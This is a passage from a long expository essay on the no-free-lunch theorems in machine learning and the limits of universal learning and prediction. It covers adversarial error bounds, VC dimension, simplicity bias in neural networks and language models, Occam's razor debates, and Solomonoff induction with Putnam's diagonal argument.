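- With probability at least 1/7 over the choice of the n examples, the algorithm returns a predictor whose error is at least 1/8.

The error here is the ordinary kind, which counts inputs from the training data as well as new ones. The adversary knows the algorithm and the number of examples, and chooses the problem before anyone draws the sample. A different learner would do well on the same problem, for instance one that ignores the data and always returns the correct rule.

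To find the problem, the adversary picks 2n inputs and makes them equally likely, with no others possible. They can be labelled in 2²ⁿ ways. A sample of n examples covers at most half of these inputs, so at least half of the test cases will be new to the learner. By the same count as before, its error on the new cases averages 1/2 over all the labellings, so its overall error averages at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must give an error at least as high as this average, and the adversary chooses that one.

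The last step is to turn an average error of at least 1/4 into a probability. Let p be the chance that a sample leads to an error of at least 1/8. Those samples lead to an error of at most 1, and the rest lead to an error below 1/8, so the average is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the average is at least 1/4, p is at least 1/7. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia (UBC) derive the same figure using a form of Markov's inequality. According to another set of UBC notes, basically the same proof strategy gives Wolpert's result on off-training-set error.

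This proof uses the uniform average only to show that a bad labelling exists. The conclusion is about a single problem, so it doesn't assume that all labellings are equally likely. It also doesn't imply that all learners are equally good, or that the bad problem will occur in practice.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof. This leaves no serious doubt about the mathematics, so any dispute has to be about what the theorem means for actual learning problems.

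The bound can be made stronger than the constants 1/7 and 1/8 suggest. If the adversary uses 1,000n inputs instead of 2n, the sample covers at most one in a thousand of them, and the average error for some labelling is at least 49.95 per cent. With enough inputs, the adversary can push the average error as close as desired to one half, which is the expected error of random guessing. MLweb's *No free lunch theorems* gives this version.

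Of the meanings of "universal" set out earlier, this rules out success with a fixed number of examples whenever the possible inputs are unlimited. For any number of examples chosen in advance, there is a problem on which the learner's average error is at least 25 per cent, far above the 5 per cent standard. But the choice of problem depends on that number, so the theorem leaves open whether a learner could eventually succeed on every problem as it sees more examples.

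For learners that predict an endless sequence, the philosopher Gordon Belot proved a set of results that also do not rely on averaging. Sterkenburg and Grünwald summarise two patterns among them. First, for each computable learner there is another that does well on every sequence where the original does well, and on some others. Second, each computable learner has an "evil twin", which succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. By the standard of the first pattern, some learners are strictly better than others, but none is best.

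### Structural risk minimisation

A useful guarantee might still be possible if the learner can have a different amount of data for each problem. The standard attempt to provide one is structural risk minimisation, a method due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The user supplies a sequence of classes of rules, usually ordered from simple to complex, and the method balances how well a rule fits the data against the complexity of its class.

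It measures complexity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and each rule answers yes inside one interval and no outside it. For any two points, some interval gives each of the four possible labellings. For three points, no interval can answer yes, no, yes, so the VC dimension is 2. Rules that use up to j intervals have a VC dimension of 2j. Given n examples, structural risk minimisation chooses the rule that minimises

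training error + c√[(d_j + ln(1/w_j) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where d_j is the VC dimension of class number j, w_j is a weight the user gives that class (the weights add up to at most 1), δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky sample, and c is a constant. A rule with many intervals can win, but only if it fits the data much better than simpler rules do.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, explains that for any rule in any of the classes, and any small tolerance, there is a number of examples after which the learner will, with high probability, do no worse than that rule, to within the tolerance. This number can depend on the chosen rule but not on where the data come from. The guarantee is stronger than eventual success, for which the number can depend on both, and weaker than a guarantee that the same number is enough for every rule.

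If there are infinitely many possible inputs, no sequence of classes, each with finite VC dimension, can together contain every possible rule. Supplying the method with a sequence of such classes therefore cannot make it universal. To prove this, take any such sequence and choose a batch of inputs for each class, larger than the VC dimension of that class, with no input in two batches. By the definition of VC dimension, each batch can be labelled in a way that no rule in its class can produce. Now define a rule that labels every batch in this way. It disagrees with every rule in every class, so it belongs to none of them.

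Sterkenburg notes that no method can give a guarantee this strong for a collection of rules that cannot be divided into such a sequence. Structural risk minimisation can still eventually approach the lowest possible error on every problem, provided that the sequence contains rules arbitrarily close to every possible rule, even if it does not contain them all.

Choosing a sequence raises the same difficulty as choosing a small class, as Ebtekar and colleagues show with a simple construction. They take any function g, however disorderly, and reverse the answer of every rule in a class wherever g is yes. The new class has the same VC dimension as the old one. Applying this to every class of intervals gives a new sequence with the same penalties and guarantees, but now the "simplest" rules are the ones that closely resemble g or its opposite.

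### Learning which bias to use

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to meta-learning, which is learning from past problems how to approach new ones. Their proof addresses the natural reply that experience can supply the bias. If rules with few intervals have worked on a thousand past problems, for example, it seems sensible to try them on the next.

They generously assume that the learner discovers the whole function behind each past problem, not just a few of its values. If every possible function is given a number, a series of problems becomes a single larger function, which takes a problem's place in the series and returns the number of the function behind it. Predicting the next problem means predicting this larger function's value at an input the learner has not seen, so the earlier count applies without change. In the yes/no case there are sixteen possible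 functions, so even if each of the first thousand problems turned out to be YYYY, problem 1,001 could still be any of the sixteen. In the nineteen-value example there are 19¹⁹ possibilities, about two septillion, and the past problems make none of them more likely than the others.

This is a formal counterpart of Hume's argument about circularity. A preference for the kinds of functions that worked before is a higher-level inductive bias, and someone has to supply it before past problems can count as evidence. The proof again depends on counting possibilities equally, this time all possible series of problems. It shows that past success cannot be the only justification for a bias, but not that past success is irrelevant in the actual world.

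The earliest organisms knew nothing, yet their descendants learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution therefore offers a way around the theorems. In the model, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. Every day brings one number x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x itself. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. Will more of them survive a new number on the fourth day than chance would predict?

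If the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, the answer is no. One creature in 6,859 survives the first three days, and the survivors' functions are still evenly spread over the nineteen possible answers to the fourth day's number, so only one in nineteen of them survives that day. Like the Bayesian statistician earlier, selection has removed the functions that failed and left the proportions of the rest unchanged.

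A slightly uneven start changes the result greatly. Suppose one creature in a thousand begins with the function f(x) = x, and the others are evenly spread as before. After three days, about 87 per cent of the survivors have that function, and about 88 per cent of all the survivors get through the fourth day. Selection has amplified a preference that was already in the population. Ebtekar and colleagues think real evolution began with such a preference, because randomly arranged molecules form simple computing machines more often than complicated ones.

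## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems apply to real problems

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that there can be no general-purpose learning algorithm. The popular argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well.
2. That average is the right yardstick for a learning algorithm.
3. So each kind of problem needs an algorithm tailored to it.

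Wolpert and Schaffer proved the first premise for errors on unseen inputs. No theorem establishes the second, which is a claim about which problems matter and how much. The conclusion has nonetheless influenced practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) cites several papers that use the theorems to justify building specialised assumptions into learners.

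### What a uniform average assumes

Giving every problem equal weight amounts to assuming that past observations carry no information about future ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) illustrate this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* with the colour of the sky. If every possible history of sky colours is equally likely, then even after 1,000 years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue.

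As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz makes a similar point about endless sequences of 0s and 1s. Under the uniform distribution, with probability 1, half the symbols will be 1s in the long run and no program can generate the sequence. Anyone who adopts this seemingly neutral distribution has therefore assumed in advance that there is no pattern to find.

The theorem about an adversary doesn't rely on an average, but Goldblum and colleagues think its relevance depends on the same issue, because a learner's failure on a problem matters only if somebody needs to solve it.

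They also prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which shows how the impossibility depends on randomness. Take n inputs and give each a random label from C equally likely classes. A classifier p assigns a probability to each class, and its loss is the logarithmic loss used in sequence prediction, in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

average loss ≥ log₂ C − [K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c] / n,

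where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity and c is a small constant. Someone who gives all classes the same probability has a loss of log₂ C, so the fraction is the most that any classifier can save. For 100 million random yes/no labels and a classifier with a million-bit program, the saving is at most about 0.01 bits per label.

The proof treats a classifier as a way to compress labels. If it predicts them well, we can store the classifier and then use very short codes for the labels to which it assigns high probability. But random labels almost never compress, so storing the classifier almost always takes at least as many bits as it saves on the labels. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one concerns the data the classifier was fitted to. A big enough network can fit random labels perfectly, but only by storing roughly as much information as the labels contain, and that doesn't help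 it predict new ones.

### Whether real data look random

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real data could have been drawn uniformly at random. They used bzip2, a common compression program, to compress a set of Amazon reviews and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. Including the program needed to decompress them, the compressed files took up 393.2 megabytes and 8.36 gigabytes, respectively. If the reviews had been drawn uniformly from all texts of that size, the chance that they could be compressed this much would be less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

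This number is less informative than it looks, because almost any regularity in such a large file will rule out a uniform draw. A better comparison is with the same data in random order, which bzip2 compressed to 836.7 megabytes for the reviews and 9.69 gigabytes for the speech. In their original order, the reviews compressed to less than half that size, and the speech to about 14 per cent less.

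Both tests concern inputs, whereas the theorems are about the labels attached to them. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used trained neural networks to compress labels. They counted the network's parameters, about 2.5 kilobytes of code, and the information needed to correct the network's mistakes as part of the compressed size. They tested several tables of data and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled pictures. For both picture sets and most of the tables, the compressed size was well below that of a plain list of the labels. This is direct evidence against uniformly random labels, at least in the datasets that researchers choose to collect. People rarely gather data where they expect to find no pattern, so the sample may make the world look more orderly than it is.

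A different kind of unevenness concerns how often each input occurs. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, measure it with Rényi entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of inputs a distribution effectively covers. If input x has probability Q(x), this effective number is

(Σ Q(x)^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α counts rare inputs more heavily. For N equally likely inputs the effective number is N, whatever α is. If one input occurs 90 per cent of the time and a thousand others share the rest equally, the number is 1,001 at α = 0, about 120 at α = 1/2, and about 2.8 as α approaches 1.

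Suzuki and Wang show that a learner needs less data when the distribution is uneven, but that a no-free-lunch theorem still holds. The adversary described earlier needs only 2n equally likely inputs to defeat a learner with n examples, so an average error of 25 per cent is still possible when the effective number of inputs is limited to 2n. If a learner makes no random choices and ignores the order of its examples, an amount of data roughly proportional to the effective number is enough to keep its test error close to its training error, however large the model.

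That guarantee helps little with photographs, which hardly ever repeat exactly, so their effective number must be enormous. Suzuki and Wang accept that their theory can't in practice explain the success of existing large models, because estimating the entropy would take at least as much data as learning does. Their theory also concerns how often inputs occur within one problem, not which problems people face. To explain how a network labels a photograph unlike any it has seen, we still need some pattern that connects inputs to labels, and a learner that prefers such patterns.

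### Learning with a preference for simplicity

Algorithms can differ in average performance when some problems count for more than others. Lattimore and Hutter weight problems by Solomonoff's prior, which favours labellings that short programs can produce. They prove that, under this prior, some algorithm has an average error below one half on unseen inputs if there are enough possible inputs and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of them.

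Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses only one pattern, in which every label is 1. A very short program produces that labelling, so its probability stays above some fixed level however many inputs there are. Labellings that are 1 throughout the training data but not everywhere else become less and less probable as the number of inputs grows. An algorithm that predicts 1 after seeing only 1s therefore has an advantage. They call this result "extremely weak", and the algorithm's error could be only slightly below one half.

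Their second result is more useful. It concerns an algorithm that looks for the simplest labelling of all the inputs that agrees with the training data. Suppose the true labelling has complexity K, meaning that a program of about K bits can produce the labels when given the inputs. If the m training examples are a small random share of the inputs, the algorithm's error rate on the others is at most roughly

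2K / m.

For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the formula gives about 2 per cent, ignoring constants that Lattimore and Hutter put at a few hundred bits. The formula has no term for the problem's subject matter.

The examples do need to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sixteen strings of four binary digits, where the correct label for each string is its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that start with 0, all their labels are 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. If tosses of a coin had decided which strings to reveal, the learner would very probably have found the right rule. (With so few strings, the choice of programming language could also affect the answer.)

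Nobody can run this algorithm exactly because the complexity it minimises is not computable, but ordinary compression programs may allow an approximation. Lattimore and Hutter call its bias universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another. The algorithm gives up performance on problems with no structure, which they consider no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

### Whether neural networks prefer simplicity

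This result would matter more in practice if ordinary learners had a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues looked for one in convolutional networks, which are designed for images and detect the same local patterns wherever they appear. They converted rows from tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special connection, so the design should be a handicap. The networks still predicted the labels of new rows well. A bound similar to the one Wilson sets out, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, accounted for most of their accuracy.

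Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on number sequences produced by short arithmetic formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produced it, and the largest version had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller ones did. But GPT-3 was trained on human writing, in which simple sequences are probably common, so it could have learned this bias from that text.

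To separate the effect of the design from that of the training, they generated sequences of 100 binary symbols from GPT-2, an earlier model, before and after training. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The table gives averages over 100,000 sequences from each source.

| Source of sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
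| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

With so many sequences, the gap between 98.36 and 98.00 is far too large to be chance, but it is tiny compared with the effect of training. Even so, a small gap in the average can occur alongside a strong preference for the very simplest sequences. If about one output in 270 were a single repeated symbol and the rest were random, that would produce this gap. In a uniform draw, such an output has a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁹. On shorter sequences of ten symbols, untrained models did give exponentially higher probability to simpler ones.

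These tests show that networks favour simplicity, but not that this preference is why they generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the connection by varying the strength of the preference. They used problems with seven yes/no inputs, which allow 128 combinations and about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. Before training, they set a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. In one type of network, the researchers could weaken this preference by drawing the initial weights from a wider range.

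They then trained networks on 64 of the cases until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as an average one. That preference still failed because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. A learner will therefore mostly arrive at complex functions unless the probability of each one falls about as fast as their number grows, as it did in the networks with the stronger preference.

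Drawing the initial weights from a wider range might also have changed the course of training. But Mingard and colleagues could accurately predict which functions training would find by combining untrained networks' bias towards certain functions with the data, which suggests that this bias explains much of the result. Goldblum and colleagues likewise attribute good generalisation mostly to a network's architecture, and cite experiments in which networks generalised well without the usual training method. This evidence counts against the idea that the training algorithm alone selects the good solutions, although functions of seven yes/no inputs are much simpler than tasks involving photographs or sentences.

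A preference for simplicity can also do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a simple rule that seems to solve one probably relies on a superficial shortcut. Such a rule can pass a test on held-back data from the same source but fail when conditions change. The paper proposes using a small network to detect these shortcuts so that a larger one can learn to avoid them.

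Networks also fail to learn some rules that are simple to write down. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many short algorithms, including some that repeat a step many times. A short program may need to run for a long time, which its length does not reflect.

### Whether simplicity is a further assumption

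The experiments do not explain why a preference for simple rules should lead to accurate predictions. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that researchers have filled this gap by invoking Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The razor has a solid basis in classical learning theory, but only for classes of rules. The guarantee for classes of limited flexibility holds even if every rule in the class is complicated. Recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of the individual rule a network finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with accuracy.

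The simplicity of a single rule depends on the language used to describe it. Counting parameters doesn't avoid this difficulty. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, which means they can fit every possible labelling of arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen points.

Compression bounds seem to be an exception, because they apply to individual rules. They hold in any programming language chosen before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if some rule with a short description fits the data, which depends on the problem. They are right that this is a substantive assumption about the world, but researchers can test it. Goldblum and colleagues measured compressed sizes with ordinary software and included the size of the decompression program, so they had little room to choose a language that made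 the data look simple. Their results support the claim that many common datasets have short descriptions in languages people use.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to defend the assumption. One is to say that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. They also object that although the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, that success is what we wanted to explain. This objection seems too strong, because an effect can be evidence for its explanation, as smoke is evidence for fire. A simple world would be a better explanation if there were evidence for it other than the success of learning algorithms, and the bzip2 results provide a little.

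Another defence is that people make data simple through the way they collect and classify it. A third defence is to make separate assumptions for separate fields. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who trace success with images to particular statistical patterns in photographs. They also cite Damien Teney and colleagues, who found in 2025 that networks' usual simplicity bias is close to ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' success with tables, because a bias can be good enough to learn with without being the best available.

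Wolpert had already considered the objection that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote him as agreeing that they aren't, and that this is why some algorithms do better than others in practice. But he holds that anyone who relies on this must show that the true distribution suits their algorithm. He adds that algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions of problems, so he regards the uniform distribution as the average case rather than an unusual one.

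Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the second average, which counts all distributions equally, needs a defence as much as the first. They also question whether the universe has any objective probability distribution over learning problems, and they place the burden of proof on Wolpert, who claims that all algorithms are equivalent. This is a good reply to that claim, but it does not refute Wolpert's weaker point, because nobody has proved from logic alone that the world suits the algorithms we use, and Hume's argument suggests that nobody will.

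Schurz tries to justify induction without assuming that the world is orderly. His method, meta-induction, records how well each available prediction method has done so far and gives more weight to those that have done better. A standard mathematical result supports it. With m methods and n predictions, and a loss between 0 and 1 on each, a suitable weighted average of the methods has an average loss at most

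√[ln m / (2n)]

above that of the best one. (The predictions can be probabilities, and the weighting depends on knowing n in advance.) For 100 methods and 10,000 predictions the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, even if an adversary chooses what happens.

Schurz's approach guarantees performance competitive with the available alternatives, so it does not conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. It gives a reason to rely on induction while induction is outperforming those alternatives, but no reason to expect that any method will work. It also requires the right answer to be revealed after each prediction. A classifier trained on one batch of medical scans and then put into use may never get that feedback.

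### Algorithms that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is a mistake to demand a general assumption about the world. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Only the first claim is plausible. A doctor and an astronomer both go beyond their data, but they can rely on different background knowledge.

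In the no-free-lunch theorems, a learning algorithm is a function of the data alone. Many standard methods also require a model, which contains the user's assumptions. Empirical risk minimisation requires a class of rules, a Bayesian method requires a prior probability for each hypothesis, and cross-validation requires a list of learners to choose from. Without these inputs, the methods give no answer.

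We can then ask whether a method makes good use of the model, or class of rules, it is given. Empirical risk minimisation approaches the best rule in any class that is not too large, while the opposite method approaches the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore conclude that empirical risk minimisation is better justified, even though the two methods perform equally well under Wolpert's average. This justification is relative to the model, so a user who has reason to think the class contains a good rule has reason to trust the result.

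The user still has to justify the model, perhaps by citing earlier findings that relied on their own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this could lead to an endless regress. They reply that the question soon stops being about machine learning and becomes Hume's original problem, which the theorems therefore do not make worse.

Their account fits neural networks less well, as they acknowledge. A network's inductive bias comes from its architecture, initial weights and training procedure, and nobody specifies it as a separate, explicit model. Because the method and the model are hard to separate, it is hard to say which model the justification would be relative to.

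### Whether each problem needs its own algorithm

The popular conclusion that we need specialised algorithms would not follow even if the uniform average were the right measure. If all algorithms tie on that average, so does one tailored to recognising faces. An engineer who expects it to do better on faces is assuming that photographs of faces are not a random draw from all possible problems, and so is no longer weighting all problems equally. The theorems do not determine how broad such an assumption can be. A useful one might cover only faces, all photographs, or every problem whose answer has a short description.

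How many different algorithms people need is therefore an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues argue that much of the work of tailoring algorithms to problems could be automated. The earlier calculation for choosing among a thousand learners also works for 100 million: with 20,000 held-back examples, the chosen learner's error on new cases will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. Training that many models would be prohibitively expensive, but the calculation shows that choosing among them would cause little overfitting.

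They also built a single learner to replace the choice engineers often make by hand between a small network for small datasets and a large one for large datasets. It takes a weighted average of the outputs of a small network, GoogLeNet, and a larger one, ViT, with a penalty for relying on the larger. The table shows the percentage of test pictures each classified correctly. ImageNet is much larger than the other two datasets.

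| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Both combined | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matched the better network on two datasets and fell about three points short on CIFAR-100. When the researchers replaced ViT with Swin, another large network, the combination came within half a point of the better network on all three. The test is modest because all three tasks are image classification and the researchers chose the two networks knowing their strengths. But it shows that a learner can adapt to the amount of data without someone choosing a different algorithm each time.

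The theorems do support a weaker conclusion, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald state without averaging over situations. For standard learning problems, any algorithm that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. A designer can therefore gain by using knowledge of a particular problem, especially when data are scarce. Under Lattimore and Hutter's rough bound of 2K/m, knowledge that reduces the unknown part of a rule from 1,000 bits to 100 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of ten. But the designer doesn't have to write a new algorithm to use this knowledge, because it can go into a general algorithm's class of rules, prior or training data.

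## Solomonoff induction and the limits of universal prediction

The broadest prior anyone has proposed covers every possible program. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically precise around 1970. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. It is nearly universal in the competitive sense, because on any data its loss exceeds that of any given program by at most a fixed amount. But no computer can carry it out, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

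### A mixture of all programs

Solomonoff induction is a weighted mixture of forecasters, like the one described earlier. The mixture can contain infinitely many forecasters, also called experts, as long as their starting weights wᵢ add up to at most 1. After each symbol, the mixture multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

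Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on two experts. One always gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.9, and the other always gives it 0.5, so the mixture initially gives it 0.7. If the first symbol is a 1, the first expert's weight rises to about 0.64, and the mixture's probability that the next symbol is a 1 rises to about 0.76.

The regret bound given earlier holds because the mixture's probability for a whole sequence x, written ξ(x), is the sum of wⱼνⱼ(x) over all experts j, where νⱼ(x) is expert j's probability. No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x), and

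loss of the mixture − loss of expert i = log₂[νᵢ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂(1/wᵢ).

Solomonoff induction treats every program as an expert. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance that ℓ tosses of a fair coin spell it out. In a suitable programming language, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture's loss then exceeds any program's loss by at most that program's length in bits.

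For example, if a 10-bit program predicts every symbol correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero and the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits, however long the data. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, so it can do this at most ten times. The guarantee is much weaker for long programs and short data. For a 1,000-bit program, it is uninformative over the first 500 symbols, because giving every symbol a probability of one half loses only 500 bits.

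The mixture also learns sources that involve chance, such as a biased coin. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states Solomonoff's bound on the mixture's error. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over the whole sequence and averaged over what the source might produce, total at most K ln 2, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source. If that program is 10 bits long, the bound is about 6.9, so on average the mixture's probability for a 1 is wrong by more than 0.1 fewer than 700 times in an endless sequence.

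### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published an argument in 1963 that rules out a computable version of such a predictor. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents the argument as a conflict between two conditions:

- The predictor is computable.
- On every computable sequence, the probability it gives to the symbol that actually comes next approaches 1.

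Any predictor that meets the first condition fails the second on the sequence that refuted Hassabis's literal claim. Each symbol in that sequence is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives its next symbol a probability above one half.

The defeating sequence can be very simple. If k of the first n symbols were 1s, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is a 1. This probability starts at one half, so we write 0. It is now 1/3, so we write 1, which brings it back to one half, and we write 0 again. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1, repeating forever. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every symbol of this sequence, although a tiny program predicts it perfectly.

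Adding the program that produces the defeating sequence as a new expert doesn't help, because the improved predictor is also computable, so another sequence defeats it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the program that defeats a predictor takes only about as long to run as the predictor, so the problem isn't confined to sequences that are extremely hard to compute.

A mixture over all computable predictors meets the second condition, so it can't be computable. Running it would require a list of the programs that always return a prediction, and no program can produce that list because of the halting problem.

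Nature may not follow a computable pattern, so Sterkenburg also considers a more modest aim, which is to do as well as any method people could use, whatever nature does. If people can use only computable methods, the regret bound guarantees that the mixture achieves this aim, but people could not use the mixture itself because it is not computable.

### Programs that stall

Solomonoff and Levin try to avoid the diagonal argument by including programs that may run forever without producing an output. The same step avoids a similar contradiction for functions on whole numbers. If a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, ... that always return a value, then the function that takes n to fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return a value. It should therefore be on the list, but it differs from each fₙ at n, which is a contradiction. If the list also includes functions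 that return no value for some inputs, the contradiction disappears, because fₙ(n) + 1 has no value where fₙ(n) has none. A program can list all the functions in this larger class by listing all programs.

Solomonoff induction bases its predictions on a universal computer that reads random bits as its program and prints 0s and 1s it cannot erase. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with x. Some programs print x and then run for ever without printing anything more, so M(x0) and M(x1), the probabilities of the two possible continuations, can add up to less than M(x).

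We can approximate M(x) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) each time a new ℓ-bit program prints x. The estimate never falls and approaches M(x). Functions that can be approximated this way, including M, are called semi-computable. For any other semi-computable function of this type, M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that function gives it. So this wider class has a universal member, unlike the class of computable predictors.

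However, the predicted probability that 1 comes after x is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and our estimates of both numbers keep rising. Suppose the estimates start at 0.02 and 0.04, so the ratio is 0.5. If we then find programs that print x followed by 0, the second estimate might rise to 0.08, and the ratio falls to 0.25. If we later find programs that print x followed by 1, the estimates might become 0.10 and 0.16, and the ratio rises to about 0.63. The ratio eventually settles down, but there is no general way to tell when, so the predictions are computable only in the limit.

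Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictor's probabilities are not semi-computable. Suppose we could approximate them from below. A program could then search for a number of 1s after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. The search must succeed, because the predictor would learn an endless run of 1s, which is computable. The program prints that many 1s, then a 0, and starts a new search. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor infinitely often gives the wrong symbol a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence. This contradicts its reliability on all computable sequences.

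Allowing any predictor that is computable in the limit doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument also applies to that class. In practice, anyone using the approximation must eventually stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument applies to it.

### Two views of what remains

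Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method. If Putnam's two conditions are both requirements, Solomonoff and Levin's definition fails because it does not meet one of them, even though it might seem the best compromise between the two.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the mixture's success. The proof of the regret bound requires only that each expert have a positive weight. Other computable weights, or biased coins in place of fair ones, yield the same class of predictors. A million-bit program could have a weight of one half, and the mixture would still be reliable on every computable sequence. Some programs must have much smaller weights than others, since at most 1,023 can have a weight above 1/1,024, but the guarantee of eventual reliability gives no reason to favour short programs.

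Ebtekar and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is not computable and defend it as a standard for learning with unlimited computing time. Their version puts all the observer's background information, perhaps including a copy of the web, in a store q that every program in the mixture can read. A long program in the store then counts as short, because a short command can fetch it. They prove that, for any rival predictor with code p and any data x,

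loss of the mixture − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant.

Here I(p : x) is how many bits lower the mixture's loss on x would be if the mixture were given p in addition to q.

Suppose x lists the winners of 1,000 evenly matched games next year, and a rival's code contains the results. The rival loses nothing and the mixture loses about 1,000 bits. This is consistent with the theorem, because access to the rival's code would remove nearly all of the mixture's loss. Now suppose the rival's code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to the games. The older bound, based on program length, would allow the rival an advantage of a million bits or more, but the new bound allows almost none.

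A second theorem limits how anyone could obtain such a rival. If a program of r bits generates predictors, even with the help of random numbers, the information they contain about x averages at most r bits plus a constant. Roughly, this is because the mixture already includes that program and everything it could generate. Filling the store indiscriminately doesn't help either. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book, so directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself.

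These results don't contradict Sterkenburg's conclusion. Ebtekar and colleagues say that every computable predictor can have unlimited regret and that their mixture may still predict badly, but they claim that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. They disagree with Sterkenburg over whether an unreachable standard can guide the design of actual learners. They think designers should try to approximate it. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of programming language and time limit, so this advice amounts to little more than considering many hypotheses.

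*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that approximating the exact mixture gives only a weak guarantee for individual sources. If a predictor's total loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits, averaged over sources using the mixture's own weights, then its total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η on the same average. But on a single source of complexity K, the extra error can be as large as roughly η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.01, that is about 10 for a 10-bit source and about 10 million for a 30-bit source, ignoring constants.

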